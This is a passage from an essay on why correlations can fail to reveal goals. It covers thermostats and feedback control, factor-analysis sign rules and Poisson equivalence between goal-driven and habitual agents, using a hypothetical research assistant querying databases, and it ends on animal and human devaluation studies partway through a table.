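Pooling can even hide a relation that is strong in every condition. *When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophy preprint, gives the example of a predator and its prey. In one phase of the ecosystem, more predators mean slower prey growth, and in the other the relation reverses. If the two phases last equally long, the overall correlation may be close to zero. An assistant might similarly query A and B together when its user is in a hurry, but choose only one when its budget is tight. Someone who doesn't record the hurry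 or the budget may find no relation between querying A and querying B.

### Thermostats and feedback control

The examples above are about correlations between means, but a means can also be uncorrelated with its own end. The usual example is a thermostat. The economist Nick Rowe, quoted in *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, observes that in a house with a good thermostat, the amount of oil burned should have a strong negative correlation with the temperature outside but no correlation with the temperature inside, even though burning oil heats the house. The furnace burns more oil on cold days, so the rooms stay at the same temperature.

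Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, worked this out with simulations. The simplest has two equations:

dO/dt = g(R − P)  
P = O + D

In terms of a house, *P* is the room temperature, *R* is the setting on the thermostat, *O* is the heating output and *D* is the effect of the weather. The first equation raises the heating as long as the room is too cold and lowers it as long as the room is too warm, and *g* determines how fast. The second adds the heating and the weather together to give the room temperature. Kennaway kept *R* at 0, set *g* to 100, let *D* wander at random and ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds. The correlations were:

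| Pair | Is there a direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Weather and room temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Heating and weather | No, only through the room temperature | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero, so both pairs with a direct link have correlations near zero. The pair without a direct link has an almost perfect correlation.

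The weather has so little correlation with the room temperature because the controller works well, and the room temperature varied only about 1/23 as much as the weather did. The correlation between heating and room temperature is zero for a different reason. With *R* fixed at 0, the first equation makes the room temperature proportional to the negative of the heating's rate of change. Over a long period, a quantity that stays within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change, because it rises through any given level about as often as it falls through it. The average of O × dO/dt over a period is the change in O²/2 divided by the length of the period, and this average shrinks toward zero as the period gets longer.

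Cziko's *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a computer task, devised by the engineer William Powers, in which a participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target while the program pushes the cursor up and down. In one run of about thirty seconds, the participant's hand movements correlated at −0.996 with the program's pushes, which the participant couldn't see. They correlated at only 0.179 with the cursor's position, which the participant was watching and controlling.

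Another version shows three cursors, each with its own disturbance. The mouse moves all three, and the participant secretly chooses one to hold on the target. The program identifies the chosen cursor as the one that correlates most weakly with the hand. In a typical run, the two ignored cursors correlate with the hand at 0.7 to 0.9, and the chosen one at about 0.1, positive or negative. A researcher who looked for the participant's goal among the strongest correlations would pick the wrong cursor.

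Both this result and the earlier one about sharing out attempts apply to a house with two heaters. If the weather is steady, the house needs a steady total amount of heat, so one heater does less when the other does more and their outputs correlate negatively. If the weather varies between mild and freezing, both heaters work harder on cold days and their outputs may correlate positively. In either case, neither heater's output has to correlate much with the room temperature.

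### What Kennaway's result assumes

Kennaway's near-zero correlations depend on the thermostat setting staying the same. When Kennaway let the setting vary as much as the weather, the correlation between heating and room temperature rose from 0.002 to 0.718, because the room then warmed whenever the setting rose. The correlations also depend on the weather changing slowly compared with the controller. In the simulation, the weather changed over about a second, while the controller responded in about a hundredth of a second. Disturbances faster than the controller gave quite different correlations, although the output still did not correlate with the variable it was meant to control.

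The controller must also have enough power. Rowe, quoted in The American Prospect, describes a driver trying to hold a steady speed on a hilly road. Normally the car's speed doesn't correlate with the position of the accelerator. But on a very steep hill, the driver may press the pedal to the floor and still slow down, so more pressure on the pedal goes with a lower speed. Similarly, if an assistant's remaining databases can't supply all the missing papers, its extra queries to B will coincide with fewer papers delivered.

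The system must also be an active controller. Kennaway notes that if someone pushes a marble in a bowl, it settles a little way up the side, and its position and the force pulling it back are both proportional to the push. All three therefore correlate strongly. A thermostat like the simulated one brings the temperature all the way back to the setting, which is why the correlation disappears.

A measure that allows for delays or nonlinear relations can find connections that the correlation coefficient misses, provided the records are detailed enough. Kennaway's blog post *Causality does not imply correlation* (2009) uses the example of a varying voltage that drives a current through a capacitor. A commenter replied that a sine wave and a cosine wave have zero correlation, yet a time shift turns one into the other, so a measure that allows for delays would find the connection. But Kennaway's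 later paper shows that when the voltage and current are sampled too rarely, the information each carries about the other disappears too. How an assistant responds to failures might therefore be visible in logs of every query but not in monthly totals.

### Are such cases rare?

Many methods for discovering causes from passive data assume faithfulness, which roughly means that two causally connected variables will be correlated unless the pattern of connections itself implies that they aren't. The standard defence, from Spirtes and colleagues, is that exceptions require an extraordinary coincidence. If exercise burns calories but also makes a person eat more, the two effects could cancel out exactly, but only for an infinitesimal share of their possible strengths.

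Weinberger (2023) argues in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* that this defence doesn't extend to thermostats. A thermostat keeps adjusting the heating until the temperature is right, so the cancellation doesn't depend on two effects happening to be equal and opposite. Engineers build such systems on purpose and living bodies contain many of them, so we should expect exceptions to be widespread. The same seems likely for agents that are good at reaching their goals. *When Dependence Disappears* adds that even inexact cancellation can cause trouble, because a very weak correlation looks the same as none in a limited sample.

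Weinberger still thinks causal inference is possible if researchers match their model to the time scale. In a house with a thermostat, turning on an oven warms a room for a few minutes but doesn't affect the average temperature over the month, so a monthly model that omits the oven is correct. This is a good reply for someone who wants to predict room temperatures, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the house has a thermostat, because the monthly model leaves out the adjustments that would reveal it.

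### Does measuring the disturbance solve the problem?

A more practical reply is to measure the weather. In *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi imagines measuring the temperature outside each morning and setting the cooling to match:

C = X − y<sub>0</sub> + e<sub>1</sub>  
Y = X − C + e<sub>2</sub>

*X* is the temperature outside, *C* the amount of cooling, *Y* the temperature inside and y<sub>0</sub> the desired temperature. The first error, e<sub>1</sub>, comes from sloppy measurement and adjustment, and e<sub>2</sub> covers all other fluctuations. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = y<sub>0</sub> − e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>, which doesn't contain *X*, so the inside temperature has no correlation with the outside temperature.

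Suppose the standard deviation is 10 degrees for the outside temperature and 0.5 degrees for each error. The correlation between cooling and inside temperature is then only −0.04. But among days with the same outside temperature, all the variation in cooling comes from e<sub>1</sub>, and the correlation is −0.71. A regression of *Y* on both *X* and *C* recovers the true effects, with one degree of cooling lowering the inside temperature by one degree.

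Rowe denies that this works. If control is perfect, the accelerator and the slope of the road move in exact step, and no regression can separate their effects. If control is imperfect, Rowe says, the regression only picks up the driver's errors. Shalizi agrees about perfect control, but in his model the errors make the regression succeed, because each one is a small accidental experiment on the cooling.

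The disagreement depends on whether the errors are independent of everything else that affects the outcome. In Shalizi's model they are, because the cooling responds only to the outside temperature, which the researcher has also measured. An ordinary thermostat responds to the room's temperature. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the heating comes on, so a researcher who doesn't know about the window will find extra heating in a colder room, even after accounting for the outside temperature.

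Even a fairly small gap in the records can greatly weaken a correlation. In Kennaway's first simulation, the room temperature equals the heating plus the weather, so its correlation with their sum is 1. When Kennaway left a tenth of the weather's variance unmeasured, the correlation between the room temperature and the heating plus the measured weather was only 0.13. The better the controller, the smaller this correlation becomes, because the room temperature varies less compared with the unmeasured part of the weather.

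In the research assistant example, logging outages at A corresponds to measuring the weather. The log would explain many of the switches to B, but assistants may also switch because of slow responses, expired passwords or missing papers, which the log may not include. If the researcher instead blocks A on randomly chosen days, these other causes will be about as common on blocked days as on open ones, so the researcher can estimate the effect of losing A without measuring them all.

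## Can a standard factor model represent a goal with interchangeable means?

A researcher who can't block databases might fit a factor model to the assistants' monthly counts, hoping the goal shows up as a factor. Whether it does depends mainly on how much the assistants differ in the number of papers they try to get. If every assistant stops at twelve, each pair of counts for A, B and C correlates at −0.5, and a single factor can't make all three correlations negative.

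### The sign rule

Since the correlation between two behaviours in a one-factor model is the product of their loadings, multiplying the three correlations among A, B and C gives:

r<sub>AB</sub> × r<sub>AC</sub> × r<sub>BC</sub> = λ<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>B</sub> × λ<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>C</sub> × λ<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>C</sub> = (λ<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>C</sub>)²

Three behaviours that all correlate negatively with one another can't share a single factor. In a one-factor model, the product of their three correlations equals the square of the product of their loadings, so it can't be negative, as the product of three negative correlations would be. The signs of the loadings lead to the same conclusion. If none of the three loadings is zero, at least two have the same sign, and those two behaviours must correlate positively.

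Calculating the loadings anyway gives an impossible result. The square of A's loading should be r<sub>AB</sub> × r<sub>AC</sub> ÷ r<sub>BC</sub>, which here is 0.25 ÷ −0.5 = −0.5, but no real number has a negative square.

Psychologists often reverse the scoring of a questionnaire item that correlates negatively with the others, but reversal can't remove all the negative correlations here. Counting queries *not* sent to A makes A's correlations with B and C positive, but B and C still correlate negatively with each other. Reversing B as well makes the correlation between A and B negative again. Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, state the sign rule this way: a one-factor model requires that some set of reversals removes every negative correlation.

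Correlations can satisfy the sign rule and still not fit one factor. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) gives an example in which one behaviour correlates at 0.6 and 0.5 with two others, which correlate with each other at only 0.1. The first behaviour's loading would have to be √(0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.73, but a loading here is a correlation, so it can't exceed 1. In *The correlation space of Gaussian latent tree models and model selection*, Shiers, Zwiernik and colleagues (2015) calculate that only about a fifth of all possible sets of three correlations, measured by volume, fit one factor.

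With four behaviours, we can also calculate each loading in more than one way, and the results must agree for one factor to fit exactly. In the earlier example of databases A and B and librarians C and D, the correlation is 0.45 within each pair and −0.73 between a database and a librarian. One factor can produce these signs, since reversing C and D makes all the correlations positive. But the square of A's loading is 0.45 when calculated from A, B and C, and 1.16 when calculated from A, C and D, so one factor can't fit these correlations exactly. A researcher who accepts an approximate fit may well report a factor that contrasts databases with people.

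A hierarchy of factors must also obey the sign rule. Suppose a general factor influences several narrower ones, which influence the behaviours, and only one path connects any two behaviours. The paths between any three behaviours then meet at a single point, which acts as a single factor for those three. Shiers and colleagues prove that the product of the three correlations can't be negative in any such tree. They also show that this result doesn't require normally distributed data, which matters for counts of queries.

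### How many factors do interchangeable means need?

The next step is to add factors. A model with *m* factors gives each behaviour *m* loadings, which we can picture as an arrow in *m*-dimensional space. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two behaviours is the inner product of their arrows, which we calculate by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. The correlation is negative when the angle between the arrows is more than 90 degrees.

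So how many arrows can all be more than 90 degrees apart? On a line there can be two, pointing in opposite directions. In a plane there can be three, for example at 120 degrees to one another. In general there can be at most *m* + 1 in *m* dimensions. Montana State University's *Vectors with Mutually Obtuse Angles* proves this for three dimensions, and the same argument works for any number:

1. Suppose there were *m* + 2 such arrows in *m* dimensions. Turn the space so that one of them points straight up.
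2. All the others must point partly downward, because each has a negative inner product with the upward arrow.
3. Flatten these *m* + 1 arrows by removing their vertical parts. For any two of them, this subtracts the product of two negative numbers from their inner product, which makes it even more negative.
4. There are now *m* + 1 such arrows in *m* − 1 dimensions. Repeating the steps eventually leaves three on a line, which is impossible because two of them would point the same way.

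Finally, by the sign rule, a model with *m* factors can have at most *m* + 1 behaviours that all correlate negatively with one another, so *k* such behaviours need at least *k* − 1 factors. Letting the factors correlate doesn't lower this minimum, because one can rewrite any such model with the same number of uncorrelated factors.

Six factors should often be enough for ten behaviours, according to Anderson and Rubin's rough comparison of the number of equations with the number of unknowns. But ten behaviours that all correlate negatively need nine factors, which is little help to someone who wanted to explain many behaviours by a few causes. Ning, Georgiou and colleagues (2013), in *Linear models based on noisy data and the Frisch scheme*, prove the *k* − 1 result without requiring the remainders to have positive variances, so relaxing that part of the model wouldn't reduce the number of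 factors.

A battery might also cover several unrelated goals, with zero correlation between the means to different goals. *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix* (Fuglede, 2014) proves a more general bound that covers this case. If each goal has at least two means, and all the means to the same goal correlate negatively, the number of factors must be at least the number of means minus the number of goals. With two goals and three means to each, the model needs four factors. With two means to each, it needs only two, and a researcher could easily mistake these factors for the two goals, although each factor is a preference between two means.

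In practice, the researcher may not find any of these factors, because the negative correlations are too weak to distinguish from chance when there are many means.

### Where the goal goes in the three-database case

Researchers often use principal component analysis to help decide how many factors to keep. This method replaces the original variables with uncorrelated ones called components, each a weighted sum of the originals. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis*, it chooses the components one after another so that each has the largest variance still available. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue.

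With three standardised counts and correlations of −0.5, the components and their eigenvalues are:

| Component | Calculation of its variance | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (x<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub>) ÷ √2 | (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 2 | 1.5 |
| (x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub> − 2x<sub>C</sub>) ÷ √6 | (6 + 3) ÷ 6 | 1.5 |
| (x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub> + x<sub>C</sub>) ÷ √3 | (3 − 3) ÷ 3 | 0 |

In each calculation, the first part comes from the variances of the counts and the last number from their correlations. The divisors √2, √6 and √3 put the components on the same scale.

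A common rule is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1, since these have more variance than a single original variable. The researcher therefore keeps the first two and can report that they explain all the variance. They show whether an assistant prefers A to B, and whether it prefers those two to C. The discarded component is the total number of papers. It has no variance because every assistant gets twelve, however it divides them among the databases, and this constancy is the mark of the goal. (It isn't proof of one, because a cap of twelve queries a month would have the same effect.)

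Rotating the factors won't reveal the goal. Since the total never varies, its covariance with any factor is zero. That covariance is proportional to the sum of the three loadings, so the loadings on every factor must add up to zero. They are 0.87, −0.87 and 0 on one of the components above, and 0.5, 0.5 and −1 on the other. No rotation can produce a factor on which all three databases load positively, as a researcher would expect for a general drive to get papers.

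The correlations also can't all be below −0.5, because the total would then have a negative variance. *Proof of a Geometric Lemma* (Rudra and Kundu, 2007) uses the same argument, with squared lengths in place of variances, to show that if all the correlations are −*ε* or lower, there can be at most 1 + 1/*ε* behaviours. So the means to a goal can all have strong negative correlations with each other only if there are few of them.

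A researcher who suspects that an agent is holding something constant can look at the last principal component, which has the least variance, instead of the first. Some statistical methods search for combinations of variables with unusually little variance. But most factor analyses of behaviour aim to explain as much variation as possible, and a quantity that an agent keeps constant contributes none.

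### Two databases and one misleading factor

With only two databases, a single factor does fit exactly. If the correlation between A and B is −0.5, loadings of about 0.71 and −0.71 reproduce it. Loadings of 1 and −0.5 also work, because one correlation can't determine two loadings. An assistant scores high on this factor if it uses A a lot and B little, so the factor describes a preference for A over B.

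Suppose the average assistant gets six papers from each database, and the two counts vary equally. An assistant that gets twelve from A and none from B is at one end of the factor, and one that does the reverse is at the other, although both deliver twelve papers. An assistant that gets six from each is in the middle, and so is one that gets no papers, because its shortfalls on A and B cancel out. The factor can therefore fit well without measuring how hard an assistant is trying.

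### Holland and Rosenbaum's theorem

So far the factor model has assumed that each behaviour rises or falls in a straight line as the factor increases. Real behaviours often don't, so one might suspect that the straight line is the problem. A theorem in Holland and Rosenbaum's *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models* (1986) shows that it isn't. The theorem covers every model that meets three assumptions:

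- **One dimension.** Each agent has a single number, θ, that influences all the behaviours. It might be the strength of the agent's goal.
- **Local independence.** Among agents with the same θ, the behaviours are independent of one another.
- **Monotonicity.** A higher θ never makes an agent less likely to show a high level of any of the behaviours.

The conclusion is that the behaviours are "conditionally associated", a term Junker (1990) explains in *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations*. We can divide the behaviours into two groups and select agents by any criterion that uses only the second group. Among the selected agents, any two scores based on the first group can't have a negative covariance, provided neither score ever goes down when a behaviour goes up.

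In the simplest case, the researcher compares two single behaviours without selecting among agents. Their covariance is the sum of the average covariance among agents with the same θ, which is zero by local independence, and the covariance between the average levels of the two behaviours at each θ. By monotonicity, if two agents differ in θ, the one with the higher θ has an average at least as high on both behaviours. The product of the differences in these averages is therefore never negative, so the covariance is never negative either. The theorem thus rules out any negative correlation, whereas the linear model allows some because its loadings can be negative.

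Substitution breaks local independence. Suppose θ is the number of papers an assistant tries to get. It is a single number, and raising it can increase the use of all three databases, so the other two assumptions may well hold. But among assistants that want exactly twelve papers, those that got ten from A need only two more from B and C combined. Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, prove that counts obtained by dividing a fixed total at random are "negatively associated", which means that any score that rises with the use of some databases has zero or negative covariance with any score that rises with the use of the others.

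Substitution can also break the other assumptions. If assistants have different favourite databases, one number isn't enough to describe them. If the most determined assistants abandon a slow database for a faster one, use of the slow one falls as θ rises, which violates monotonicity.

The theorem can reveal a problem that the ordinary correlations don't show. Suppose half of the assistants make six queries each and the other half make eighteen, and each query is equally likely to go to A, B or C. The total has a mean of 12 and a variance of 36, so all three correlations are (36 − 12) ÷ (24 + 36) = 0.4. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.63 fits them perfectly. The assistants that queried C exactly ten times must all have made eighteen queries. That leaves eight for A and B together, so among these assistants A and B correlate at −1. No model that meets the three assumptions can produce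 this.

Junker shows that completely dropping any one of the assumptions leaves a model that can fit any set of yes-or-no behaviours. Without monotonicity, for example, θ can be a code for everything the agent did. An assistant that used A, didn't use B and used C would get the binary fraction 0.101. This number determines all three behaviours, so they are trivially independent given θ, but the model has only relabelled the data. Dropping the limit on the number of dimensions allows a separate θ for each behaviour, and a model with *k* − 1 factors for *k* behaviours is nearly as uninformative.

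Passing the theorem's simplest test doesn't show that there is only one dimension. Ellis and Sijtsma (2023), in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*, describe ten test items, five of which depend on one factor and five on another, independent factor. None of the correlations between items is negative, so the items pass the test even though they have two separate causes. Negative correlations are also compatible with a single goal.

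Local independence is much more plausible for the ability tests that factor analysis grew out of. Ellis and Sijtsma mention Louis Guttman's "first law of intelligence", according to which any two intelligence items have a non-negative correlation in any population not artificially selected. Solving one puzzle doesn't usually remove a person's reason to solve the next, but getting a paper from A removes the reason to request it from B. The psychologist Else Frenkel-Brunswik raised an early objection of this kind to factor analysis in her work on human motives.

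### When a factor does measure the strength of a goal

Defenders of factor analysis can fairly reply that a constant total is an extreme case. When agents differ greatly in how strongly they pursue a goal, the factor model can pick this up. The earlier example of three equally popular databases and an average of twelve attempts shows how:

| Standard deviation of the total | Correlation between any two databases | Eigenvalue of the total | Eigenvalue of each preference component |
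|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.9 | +0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

As the assistants' totals differ more, the total changes from being the last principal component to being the first. In the bottom row, it accounts for two thirds of the variance, and a one-factor model gives all three databases a loading of 0.71.

This factor can have a clear meaning. Suppose each assistant makes attempts at random times at its own average rate, and these rates have a mean of 12 a month and a standard deviation of 6. The variance of the total is then 12 + 36 = 48, as in the bottom row. Among assistants with the same rate, the counts for A, B and C are independent, as in the earlier Poisson case. All three of Holland and Rosenbaum's assumptions hold, and the factor is the rate at which an assistant tries to get papers. The model therefore works well for someone who wants to rank assistants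 by their effort.

The reply therefore works when the differences in effort are large compared with chance variation and the assistants' preferences are fairly similar. It fails when agents stop at about the same point, or when differences in preference cancel out the differences in effort. Even where it works, the factor measures only how agents differ. If two hundred assistants pursue a goal equally strongly, there is no variation in strength for a factor to explain, however important the goal is to each of them.

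One could also keep the factor for effort and let the remainders correlate, so that the model allows for competition between databases. The more usual remedy, which Bollen describes, is to add latent variables until no association remains, but for a constant total that only produces the preference factors. Correlated remainders better describe what the assistants do, but correlations alone can't determine them. In the middle row of the table, differences in the total contribute +0.33 to each correlation and sharing out the attempts contributes −0.33. The researcher sees only the sum, which is zero, and would see the same zero if the assistants used the three databases for unrelated reasons. A model with a term for blocking may be able to separate these cases, but fitting it requires data from trials in which someone has blocked a means.

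### Scoring the end instead of the means

Another reply is that the researcher has measured the wrong thing. If A, B and C are interchangeable, we could record only whether an assistant got the paper, regardless of which one it used. Junker's list of acceptable ways to score a group of items includes an "at least one" score, which is 1 if any item in the group is 1. With this score, an assistant gets 1 for a task if it got the paper from database A, B or C, and 0 otherwise.

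In this example, each task asks for one paper. Half of the assistants have the goal and get the paper in 90% of tasks, and the other half get it in 10%. Those that succeed are equally likely to have used any of the three databases. Within a single task, using one database correlates with using another at −0.2. But the chance of getting the paper in both of two tasks is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the outcomes were unrelated, so outcomes correlate across tasks at (0.41 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = 0.64. One factor with a loading of 0.8 on every task reproduces the correlations across tasks and separates the assistants that have the goal from those that don't.

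Scoring outcomes works here because getting one paper doesn't remove the reason to get a different one. If two tasks require the same paper, or share a budget that covers only one, success in one makes success in the other less likely and the original problem returns. The tasks also have to be hard enough that some assistants fail, or the scores won't vary.

The bigger limitation is that the researcher must guess the goal before deciding which behaviours count as reaching it. Suppose all the assistants want papers equally and get them in 90% of tasks, but half always use databases and the other half always write to librarians. A researcher who hasn't thought of librarians records only whether the assistant got the paper from a database. The chance is 90% for half the assistants and 0% for the rest, so the scores correlate across tasks at 0.82. This correlation comes from a preference for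 databases, though it looks like strong evidence of a factor for wanting papers. If the researcher also counts papers from librarians, every assistant has the same 90% chance in every task and the correlation falls to zero.

In this example, the wrong guess about the goal produces a strong factor and the right guess produces none, so the researcher can't choose between possible goals by picking the scoring method that gives the highest correlations. Scoring outcomes is most useful when there is independent evidence about what the agents are trying to achieve and which means lead to it, and the remaining question is how much they differ in pursuing it.

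## Can correlations tell a goal from a set of habits?

A single factor that fits the data well may not be a goal. Assistants with three separate habits can produce exactly the same counts, and therefore the same factor, as assistants with the goal of getting papers.

### Two assistants with the same records

Suppose a goal assistant makes a random number of attempts each month, following a Poisson distribution with mean θ. For each attempt, it picks A, B or C with probabilities p<sub>A</sub>, p<sub>B</sub> and p<sub>C</sub>. A habit assistant runs its three routines independently, and their monthly counts follow Poisson distributions with means θp<sub>A</sub>, θp<sub>B</sub> and θp<sub>C</sub>, which add up to θ.

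Take any three counts *a*, *b* and *c*, with total *n*. The goal assistant produces them if it makes *n* attempts and divides them in this way, which has probability:

[exp(−θ) θ<sup>n</sup> ÷ n!] × [n! ÷ (a! b! c!)] × p<sub>A</sub><sup>a</sup> p<sub>B</sub><sup>b</sup> p<sub>C</sub><sup>c</sup>

The two *n*! terms cancel. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, exp(−θ) is the product of exp(−θp<sub>A</sub>), exp(−θp<sub>B</sub>) and exp(−θp<sub>C</sub>), and θ<sup>n</sup> is the product of θ<sup>a</sup>, θ<sup>b</sup> and θ<sup>c</sup>. Rearranging gives:

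[exp(−θp<sub>A</sub>) (θp<sub>A</sub>)<sup>a</sup> ÷ a!] × [exp(−θp<sub>B</sub>) (θp<sub>B</sub>)<sup>b</sup> ÷ b!] × [exp(−θp<sub>C</sub>) (θp<sub>C</sub>)<sup>c</sup> ÷ c!]

This is exactly the probability that the habit assistant produces the same counts. Statisticians call this the splitting property of the Poisson distribution. For example, if θ is 12 and the three databases are equally popular, the probability of four queries to each is 0.1144 × 0.0652 = 0.0075 for the goal assistant and 0.1954³ = 0.0075 for the habit assistant.

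Even if goal assistants differ in θ and in their favourite database, each one has a possible habit assistant whose three routines run at matching rates. A population of goal assistants therefore has the same correlations as a population of the matching habit assistants, and every factor solution fits both equally well. If θ has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6, as in the earlier example, all three databases have loadings of 0.71 in both populations. The factor measures how hard each goal assistant tries to get papers, but among the habit assistants it might measure how busy their users are, if a busy user makes all three routines run more often.

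More data won't help distinguish the two populations, because their counts have the same distribution, not just the same correlations. The time of each query may not help either. If the goal assistant makes its attempts at random times at a constant rate, its queries to each database also occur at random times, just like those of a separate routine.

### When the assumptions fail

The equivalence depends on three assumptions about the goal assistant, the first of which is that its number of attempts follows a Poisson distribution. If it instead always stops at twelve papers, the counts correlate negatively, which independent routines can't produce.

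The second is that each choice of database is independent of the others. Suppose the goal assistant makes a Poisson number of attempts each month, with a mean of 12, but picks one database at random for all of that month's attempts. Each database's count then has a variance of 36, and any two counts have a covariance of −16, so they correlate at −0.44. Independent routines with fixed rates would give a correlation of zero.

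The third is that the databases always work, or at least that the records don't show what the assistant does after a failure. If A sometimes fails, the goal assistant will tend to query B or C soon afterwards, and a detailed log would show this. Each failure is a small accidental blocking experiment, so such a log is no longer purely passive data.

When the first or second assumption fails, the researcher can rule out three independent habits, but not habits in general. A single routine could send twelve queries a month and roll a die to choose the database for each, without checking whether a paper arrived. It would produce the same negative correlations as the goal assistant that stops at twelve. A habit assistant could match any passive record by responding to each situation with the same actions, in the same proportions, as the goal assistant. As long as each action keeps leading to the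 same result, the researcher can't tell from the records whether an assistant acts because of the situation or because of the result.

### Blocking one database

Suppose θ is 12, the three databases are equally popular, and A is then blocked. Before the block, both assistants get an average of 4 papers from each database. The goal assistant notices that A is down and makes all its attempts on B and C, so its averages for A, B and C become 0, 6 and 6. The habit assistant still sends four queries to A, which fail, and runs its other routines as before, so its averages become 0, 4 and 4.

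A single blocked month is weak evidence because the counts vary by chance. If B and C together supply twelve papers that month, the result is 2.4 times as likely with the goal assistant as with the habit assistant. If they supply 120 papers over ten blocked months, the ratio is about 5,700. The ratio is exactly 1 for any number of months with all three databases open. A strong positive factor is therefore compatible with either kind of assistant, but blocking a database can distinguish these two.

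However, a habit assistant with a practised fallback that picks B or C at random would also average 0, 6 and 6. Devaluation, which psychologists developed in experiments on animals, would help distinguish a goal from a set of habits.

### Devaluation in rats

A hungry rat may press a lever because pressing brings food, or because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. To find out which, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type without their having to press. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in another.

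The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method as repeatedly pairing sucrose pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. All the rats could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats.

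The control group matters because illness alone might make a rat less active. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Withholding food during the final test also matters, because rats that received the pellets could have learned on the spot that pressing now brought something unpleasant, and even a habit could have weakened. Without the pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant. These correspond to the belief and desire criteria for a goal.

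In 1982, Adams varied how much training rats received. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that moderately trained rats press less after the food is devalued, but extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists concluded that repetition had turned a goal-directed action into a habit. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports that not every later study has found this effect.

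Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets, so the amount of training may not matter most. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate and has little chance to notice that pressing more brings more food. De Wit and colleagues also cite an experiment in which rats could choose between two responses during training and remained goal-directed even after extensive practice. If this holds more generally, agents that regularly choose among several means may be less prone to habits than agents with only one. But Turner and Balleine's rats, which learned two responses to separate signals, did form habits. When these rats could earn the pellets again, those with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the others, so a failed devaluation doesn't explain why they had kept pressing earlier.

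A rat can also persist because it hasn't found out that the food is now unpleasant. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half of the rats received lithium chloride immediately after tasting the sugar, and the rest received it six hours later, too late to cause much aversion. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. The first action therefore looked like a habit. In a second experiment, all the rats had the immediate injection, and those that tasted the sugar again before the test performed the first action less than those that tasted only water. This suggests that the first action did depend on the sugar's value, but only once the rats had tasted the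 sugar again after the injection.

### Contingency degradation

Contingency degradation keeps the reward's value the same but changes how much the action helps to get it. The experimenter makes the reward at least as likely when the agent does nothing as when it acts. An agent that acts to get the reward should then stop, while one that acts from habit should continue.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used this test on students who could press a key to earn coins. They measured how much pressing helped by subtracting one probability from another:

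ΔP = P(coins | press) − P(coins | no press)

During training, pressing brought coins with a probability of 0.6 and waiting never did, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought coins with a probability of 0.6, but waiting now brought them with a probability of 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. The coins were as valuable as before, but waiting had become the better way to get them.

This resembles blocking, except that the other means is doing nothing. The research assistant would face a similar change if a librarian started putting every requested paper in the user's folder. The goal assistant would stop querying the databases, and the habit assistant would keep querying them.

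In animal experiments, when the link between an action and its reward changes, responding falls more slowly after longer training. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reproduces this with a computer model that has two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One adapts quickly to rewards, and the other is a default that gradually learns to copy it. If the link changes early in training, the default hasn't yet learned the rewarded action, so the model adjusts quickly. After long training, the default has learned it and the model adjusts more slowly. Such a model can gradually become less flexible without a distinct switch between modes.

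Devaluation and contingency degradation don't always give the same result, so an agent can count as goal-directed by one test and habitual by the other. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which damage to parts of the hippocampal region made rats insensitive to contingency degradation but left them sensitive to devaluation. An agent can apparently keep track of what a reward is worth and still fail to notice that its action no longer makes the reward more likely.

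### Attempts to create habits in people

The best-known evidence that repetition creates habits in people comes from a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce this effect in five experiments with 304 people in total. The Bayes factor in the table is how many times more strongly the data support a model in which training doesn't affect sensitivity to devaluation than one in which it does. A value below 1 favours an effect.

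| Experiment | People | Task | Devaluation | Amounts of training compared | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press pedals to avoid shocks | Disconnect one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| 1B | 72 | Press pedals to avoid loud noises | Remove one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
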